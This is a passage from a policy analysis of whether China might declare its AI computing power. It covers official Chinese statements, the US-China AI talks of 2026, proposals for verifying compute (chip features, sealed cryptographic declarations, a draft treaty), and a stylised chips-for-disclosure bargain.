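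In the passage on outer space, by contrast, the office listed concrete measures such as registering space objects, giving notice when spacecraft re-enter the atmosphere, and opening launch sites to the public. It also promoted the draft treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia first submitted in 2008, although the draft leaves verification to a possible later agreement. So Chinese officials are willing to discuss transparency in a new field of technology. They may have left it out of the AI passage because that passage covers only military uses, or because no treaty was under discussion.

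Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text of the government's July 2025 plan, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". It treats compute as infrastructure that the world should build more of, and calls for common standards for computing power. Such standards would be useful for a declaration, which would need an agreed unit, but the plan proposes them to help countries develop AI.

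Xi Jinping came somewhat closer to the subject of oversight at the Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026, when he called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He did not say who should do the monitoring, and he appears to have meant each country's own laws and systems. He also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, which resembles the principle of undiminished security for all. He did not mention declaring compute or any form of verification, but a ceremonial speech is an unlikely place to announce such a policy, so the omission is weak evidence of China's position.

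The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on July 31, Fudan University (2026) reported. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's stated aims as cooperation, governance and the safe and fair development of AI.

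China has preferred inspections by international bodies in the past, and it has now founded an international body for AI. But the United States would probably not trust that body to inspect Chinese data centers, because China launched and hosts it. The chemical weapons inspectors are credible partly because they work for a body that both countries helped to create.

### Chinese scientists on verification

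Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Venice calling for research on verification. Its signatories included Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They wanted states to be able to check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. The methods they mentioned included independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips.

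Less than a year later, the Chinese internet regulator accused Nvidia of building tracking into its chips. The two positions can be reconciled, because the scientists wanted countries to develop and test the methods together, whereas under the American proposal the United States would have set the requirement itself.

Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American group that favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. The closest any official quoted in it comes to endorsing checks is a 2023 call by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, for stronger "detection and evaluation" throughout an AI system's life. None of the officials or scientists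 quoted asks for one state to verify another's claims. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so it would probably have included such a request from a Chinese official if it had found one.

A few Chinese scientists with access to the government support verification, but there is no public sign that the government does. Their statement was about safety claims, and agreeing that someone should check whether a model is safe does not commit anyone to letting inspectors count chips.

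### The talks with Washington in 2026

Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* recounts. The dialogue would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). President Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

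According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think the new talks would be happening if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI rules and then spread them to the world. Chinese state media and commentators instead argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

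Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, then recommended the dialogue because it would show Americans where China was going with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's "vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it". Chinese scholars of arms control might have quoted this as proof of their argument that transparency favors the stronger party. Chu was speaking for herself at a public event, years after leaving the embassy, but her old job was enforcing the kind of rules that a compute declaration would help to enforce.

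The two governments filled in some details when Xi visited Washington in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

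China would find an AI incident harder to report than a missile launch, because a launch notice advertises a working weapon. An AI incident would usually be a failure, such as a model its developers could not control, and reporting it might reveal how advanced the model was and how its safeguards had failed. Without a definition of an incident, either government can decide that its own failures don't count as incidents.

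On November 10, before leaving for the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Sharing a testing method reveals much less than sharing test results, and it doesn't require either side to disclose how much compute it has.

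In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump rejected global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

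| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | What China has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To begin a dialogue on AI | Nothing specific |
| Washington, September | Regular talks and a channel for incidents | Perhaps some serious incidents, which neither side has defined |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Nothing specific |

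None of these agreements obliges China or the United States to disclose a chip, a data center or a training run.

### How closely this follows the nuclear pattern

China's approach to AI most clearly resembles its nuclear policy in the promises it makes. Outsiders can't check a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, just as they can't check a pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons. China and the United States both seem comfortable making such pledges about AI.

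China also keeps control of what it discloses, as it does with missile tests. The ministry can change how it counts, and laboratories can leave a ranking, without breaking any agreement. The withdrawal from the Top500 resembles the end of the weapons laboratory visits after the Cox Report, since both came after Americans had begun to treat Chinese laboratories as a threat.

China refuses to publish even a maximum for its nuclear arsenal, yet it announces its national total of AI computing power every few months and has set a target for 2030. This fits the view that nuclear secrecy exists mainly to protect the weapons, since publishing a computing total doesn't help an enemy destroy a data center. The difference could also be simply that the computing figures come from economic agencies that want to attract investment and show progress, while the missile force answers to the military. China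 might still be as secretive about the compute its armed forces use as it is about their warheads.

Chinese officials object to demands for information on nuclear weapons, but in their main statements on AI they object to being denied technology, and they have not asked the United States to reveal its compute.

China has been able to support international governance of AI without saying whether it would let inspectors into its data centers. One reason may be that the United States has not asked it to declare its AI compute. In nuclear diplomacy China refuses American demands for openness, but on AI the United States resists the global framework that China calls for. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in September that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any scheme of global control over the technology.

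## 2025 to 2026: terms on which China might declare its compute

In 2025, researchers made three proposals for what a request to declare compute might contain. The proposals differ widely, and the most demanding would require nearly every group of AI chips in the country to be registered.

### What the proposals would ask for

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. Much of it concerns the "transparency-security tradeoff", the problem described by Coe and Vaynman that inspections can reveal too much. The tradeoff is worse when the information is sensitive or inspectors see more than they need, and milder when the rival already knows most of the information from satellites and spies. By these tests, too, a chip factory's yield is much more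 sensitive than the address of a known data center.

The report also covers an unequal burden of proof, which comes from the difficulty of ruling out undeclared data centers rather than from a difference in strength between states. Harack and colleagues point out that a known, limited supply of chips makes it easier to rule them out, because the more chips a state accounts for, the fewer it can be hiding.

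That help would probably be worth less to China than to the United States, though this is an inference. Outsiders know fairly well how many chips American companies have bought. For China they have to estimate smuggled chips too, and ChinaTalk's high estimate of those is seven times its low one. Even a complete and honest Chinese declaration would therefore leave more room for suspicion than an American one.

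Baker and colleagues proposed six ways of checking how states use large numbers of AI chips:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Each method is meant to be able to catch a violation without the others. China would have to account for what thousands of chips did over several months, while the system kept China's models, data and code confidential. China would be declaring how it used its chips, but inspectors would also need a count of them, because they would compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time.

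China would probably object most to relying on features inside the chips, since its regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking. Harack and colleagues think the worry is hard to settle, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They recall that when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistan similarly feared that the devices might let Washington stop it from using the weapons. Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust because they can be simple enough for both countries to inspect, and factories can make them on older production lines.

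The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), goes much further. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day, and the smallest in the second year. Inspectors could check samples of chipmakers' sales records, including Huawei's, and might visit aluminum smelters to make sure nobody had turned them into data centers.

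The draft needs this much detail because a fairly small cluster could break the rule quickly. By its figures, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in a little over a day. A national total, however accurate, would not help inspectors find a cluster that size.

Scher and colleagues also sketched a gradual route to the treaty, which they called hypothetical.

| Stage | What China and the United States would disclose |
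|---|---|
| One | Limited declarations of what each learns from tracking chips and AI research |
| Two | Confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centers, plus advance notice of the largest training runs |
| Three | Trial checks of how each uses its chips, while they negotiate limits |
| Four | Everything the full treaty requires |

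The order of the stages is awkward for China. In stage two, it would have to tell the United States where its important data centers are, before the United States had accepted any limit. Withdrawing would also be difficult, because a state would have to give 12 months' notice and then give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule is the same for every state, but Chinese leaders may see their chip factories as their only protection against American export controls.

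### Declaring less, or declaring it differently

A government that feared exposure could ask for a declaration that revealed less than these proposals do.

China could report a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents on its soil. If Washington subtracted ChinaTalk's medians for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, it would estimate that between 140,000 and 1.14 million had been smuggled. That protects China, but Washington would learn little more than it knows now. A range can still be useful as a promise for the future, like the warhead ceiling that Wu Riqiang recommended, because a later discovery of 4 million would show that China had broken the promise or lied. Harack and colleagues similarly think that even aggregate figures on military computing could reassure a rival.

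**The leader declares first.** The United States could publish its own total and its largest clusters before China published anything. Both sides could then see whether the definitions worked, and China could no longer complain that Washington demands openness it does not practice. But China's own declaration would still reveal just as much about its chips. The American declaration would also be hard to produce, since American cloud companies are secretive about who uses their compute, and Washington would have to trust China to follow.

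**An international body.** China could send its figures to an organization that is barred from passing them on, as it does with civilian nuclear material. Harack and colleagues expect the inspected state to prefer an intermediary and the inspecting state to want direct access, which gives it better information. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a third party and letting the two governments take over later. Another compromise is for an international body to judge whether each country's own regulator applies agreed standards, as happens in civil aviation. But Washington would have little reason to accept a Chinese regulator's word about smuggled American chips. No suitable body exists yet, and a new one could leak information or take in spies, as the inspection teams in Iraq did.

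**Confidential checks.** In principle, a computer could examine China's full records and report only whether China was complying. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data center, preferably in a third country, which both governments would inspect and guard. China would supply encrypted data. Each side would review the other's software before it ran, and either could wipe the machines in an emergency.

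Such a center probably couldn't handle the most sensitive data yet, because it would have to withstand attacks by both governments' intelligence services. Human experts could judge things that software can't, but they can't be made to forget what they saw. In the most extreme arrangement the report describes, assessors would live in isolation for years after seeing secret data.

Even a perfectly secure check can reveal too much if the other side can keep asking questions. Suppose China's total is between 1 million and 3 million, and Washington may ask whether it is above any number it chooses. If each answer halves the range, five answers narrow it to 62,500, which reveals nearly as much as declaring the total. An agreement would have to fix the questions in advance. It would also need another way to test the records, because the check would give false answers if the records were false.

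**Sealed declarations.** Cryptography also lets a state fix its declaration now and reveal parts of it later. Harack and colleagues call this cryptographic escrow, and it could work as follows:

1. China lists every site with its chips, and adds a long random number to each entry.
2. A computer converts each entry into a short string of characters called a commitment. Nobody can work backward from the string to the entry, and any change to the entry would produce a different string.
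3. China gives the United States the strings and keeps the entries.
4. Later, the United States picks some of the strings. China reveals those entries with their random numbers, and the United States recalculates the strings to confirm that China has changed nothing.

The random numbers prevent the United States from testing every plausible chip count until one matches.

Opening a few entries can expose a dishonest list. If 10 of 200 entries are false and the United States picks 20 at random, it has about a 66% chance of picking at least one false entry, though it would still need an inspection to recognize the entry as false. Random picks cannot expose a site that China left off the list, but if American satellites later found one, the United States could ask for its entry, and China could not add one after the fact.

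The delay also helps China, because compute figures quickly become less sensitive. By the time China opened a 2027 entry in 2029, the smugglers it could expose might have moved on and the chips might be two generations old. An entry that old would also do less to reassure Washington. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with long delays and shortening them as confidence grows.

The two governments could also use sealed declarations to avoid arguing about who goes first. Each would hand over its strings on the same day, and they would open matching entries together, so neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's.

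**Military compute.** All these designs are harder to apply when the chips belong to the armed forces. Harack and colleagues would let each state exempt a few sites at first, although the number and size of the exemptions would give others some idea of how much compute its military has. They also describe data centers built into shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal the container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place while its sensors kept reporting. The idea is speculative, and a rival might find the container by causing a small earthquake and noting when the sensors detected the tremor.

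### What the United States could pay with

These designs reduce what China would lose by declaring its compute, but they don't give it a reason to declare. The United States could offer something in return, and the main options differ in how easily it could withdraw them.

| Payment | What China would gain | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy AI chips | More compute within months | It could stop future shipments but not recover delivered chips |
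| Relief from controls on chipmaking equipment and memory | Lasting growth in its own production | Only partly, by cutting off parts and servicing |
| A binding limit on American AI development | A gap that stops growing | Yes, by leaving the treaty |
| Equal status in making the rules | A veto, and recognition as a leading AI power | Yes, at some diplomatic cost |

China would probably value equipment more than finished chips, and Washington would be least willing to sell it.

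The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give China American restraint and higher status without requiring it to buy chips, though it does not present these as terms for declaring compute. Its cap on training applies to everyone but restricts the United States more, because the largest American clusters are much more powerful than China's. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that could amend the treaty only by consensus, so each could veto changes. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for the treaty does not exist. President Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November 2026 supports the second point.

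A narrower bargain would cover only exported chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use these chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would open to inspection only the data centers that held the new chips, and would not have to declare its Huawei chips. Washington would learn more about the chips it had sold but little about China's total compute. Harack and colleagues think states could verify an agreement like this today if the seller can tolerate some risk of misuse.

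The United States could also sell access to chips in American data centers. It would keep the hardware and could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Because this control would give Washington a strong advantage, Beijing would have an equally strong reason not to depend on that access.

### How chip sales have figured in bargaining

Chip sales are already part of US–China bargaining, although neither government has publicly proposed trading them for information about compute. The United States halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that month that the reversal was part of a trade deal involving Chinese rare-earth magnets.

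After a summit with Xi later that year, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and importers paid a 25% tariff, so the American government was earning money from the sales as well as using them in diplomacy.

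Beijing then limited the imports. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while the stockpile stayed in Hong Kong. This is the best available evidence of how much China would give up for chips, and it suggests that the government would give up less than its companies. Chinese companies need more compute, but officials want them to depend less on American suppliers. Beijing may also be holding out for better chips or terms.

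On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip export rules again. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except to data centers run by American companies. Data centers abroad that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a license or face future restrictions. The license requirement does not cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

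Washington has therefore begun to restrict rented compute without waiting for China to declare it. American officials should also learn from license applications who is renting compute and how much. If so, China will soon have less to offer in negotiations over declaring its compute, because Washington will already have collected part of the information.

It is unclear whether the rule was meant as leverage. Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, but American officials also disagreed. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Trump said that one side in his administration wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales as Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned days earlier. Hindustan Times' *US tightens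 AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics", which could refer to the US or the Chinese government.

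In less than 20 months, Washington halted sales of one chip, let them resume, allowed sales of a better one and tightened the rules on data centers abroad. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to question whether the United States would keep a promise to supply chips.

### An illustrative bargain

A simple calculation shows what China might ask for. Suppose that new export controls would cost China 1 million chips a year. Without a declaration, Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington will impose them. With one, it thinks the chance is 50%, because American officials would see where to tighten. (All these figures are invented.) The expected cost of declaring is

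(0.50 − 0.30) × 1,000,000 = 200,000 chips a year

A guaranteed right to buy 250,000 extra chips a year would more than make up for this. Assuming an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales came to about 80,000 chips in three months, or a rate of 320,000 a year. An offer of 250,000 chips in total, rather than 250,000 extra, would have given China nothing it didn't already have while those sales continued.

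Whether the purchases are guaranteed matters even more. If Beijing thinks there is only a 60% chance that Washington will deliver, a promise of 250,000 chips is worth 150,000 to it, and the bargain fails. The bargain also fails if Washington would cancel the purchases whenever it imposed the new controls, because China would then receive the chips only half the time and would need a promise of 400,000 to break even.

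The deeper problem is that Washington could stop selling chips after China has made a disclosure it can't take back. Suppose China declares everything, buys its 250,000 chips in the first year, and is then cut off. If the declaration makes it lose 200,000 chips a year for five years, the total loss is 1 million. Compute data goes out of date, so it may be fairer to assume that the annual loss halves each year. The total is then about 388,000, which is still more than the 250,000 chips China received.

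China could protect itself by asking for all the chips at the start, since Washington can't take those back either. But then the United States would carry the risk of handing over the chips and getting a false declaration, or none.

### Splitting the exchange into stages

Both governments can limit their losses by carrying out a bargain in small stages. The table compares carrying it out all at once with using five equal stages, each of which raises the chance of new controls by four percentage points.

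| | All at once | In each of five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips China may buy | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected cost to China of what it discloses | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| China's loss if it discloses and Washington does not pay | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips gone if Washington pays and China does not disclose | 250,000 | 50,000 |

China also gains 10,000 chips from each completed stage. If Washington honored four stages and cheated on the fifth, China would have gained 40,000 chips and lost 40,000, leaving it no worse off than if it had never started.

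Real information doesn't divide neatly into parts. A factory's yield, for example, is a single number that China can't reveal a fifth at a time. So China would have to disclose the least sensitive items first and the most sensitive last, with larger payments toward the end. It might begin with a national range in an agreed unit, which would reveal little because its ministry already publishes totals. It could then declare its homegrown clusters, provide a sealed list of sites, and finally allow checks on how it uses imported chips.

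Smuggled chips would come last, and the natural offer in return for declaring them is an amnesty. Washington could promise not to punish the Chinese owners of chips declared by a certain date. Scher and colleagues propose a related domestic scheme in which each government would buy unregistered chips or let owners keep them in monitored facilities. An amnesty would reward people who had broken American law, and it might encourage more smuggling if buyers expected another one. It would also need to limit how officials used the information, since a list of chip models could still help them find the sellers.

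If a bargain has a fixed number of stages, neither side has future payments to lose by cheating in the last one. If both expect cheating then, they have less reason to be honest in the stage before. Annual declarations with annual purchases avoid a known last stage, and they suit compute figures, which go out of date quickly. Harack and colleagues add that even impatient states can cooperate if they deal with each other often and catch cheating fast.

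China's terms will change over time. If Huawei and its suppliers catch up, American chips will be worth less to China, so Washington will have less to offer. But a declaration would also expose fewer weaknesses, so China might ask for less. If Somala and Bye are right about Huawei, chips will remain a serious offer for a few years.

### Should anyone pay?

Some Americans would say that giving China chips in exchange for openness arms a rival. The quarter of a million H200s in the example would add about 14% to the compute that ChinaTalk counted on Chinese soil, and some of them could end up doing military work. The same chips would equal less than 2% of American compute, so they would not close the gap. Washington has also sold H200s without getting any information about China's compute in return, and asking for a declaration would have improved that deal. The objection is much stronger if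 the alternative is to sell nothing, which looks more likely after the November rule. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the pendulum was swinging toward tighter controls.

Others expect Beijing to accept concessions and then delay. Its suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 supports this view. China has a better record under finished agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests offering concessions in return for declarations and never for meetings. The United States took a similar approach when it withheld full nuclear cooperation until China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

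Chinese negotiators could make the same complaint about Washington, which changed its chip policy repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Small stages protect each side from the other's delays, but they can't make either government want to continue.

A third view, that China will declare nothing without a concession in return, is too strong for the least sensitive items. China publishes national compute totals and gives notice of some missile tests without any visible concession, and it might declare a range for status or because the United States did the same. The view is more convincing for smuggled chips, rented capacity and factory yields, which China has never volunteered information about.

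China's government has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to give up its most sensitive data for permission to buy 250,000 more. It might do so in exchange for chipmaking equipment or a limit on American AI development, but the United States has shown no sign of offering either.
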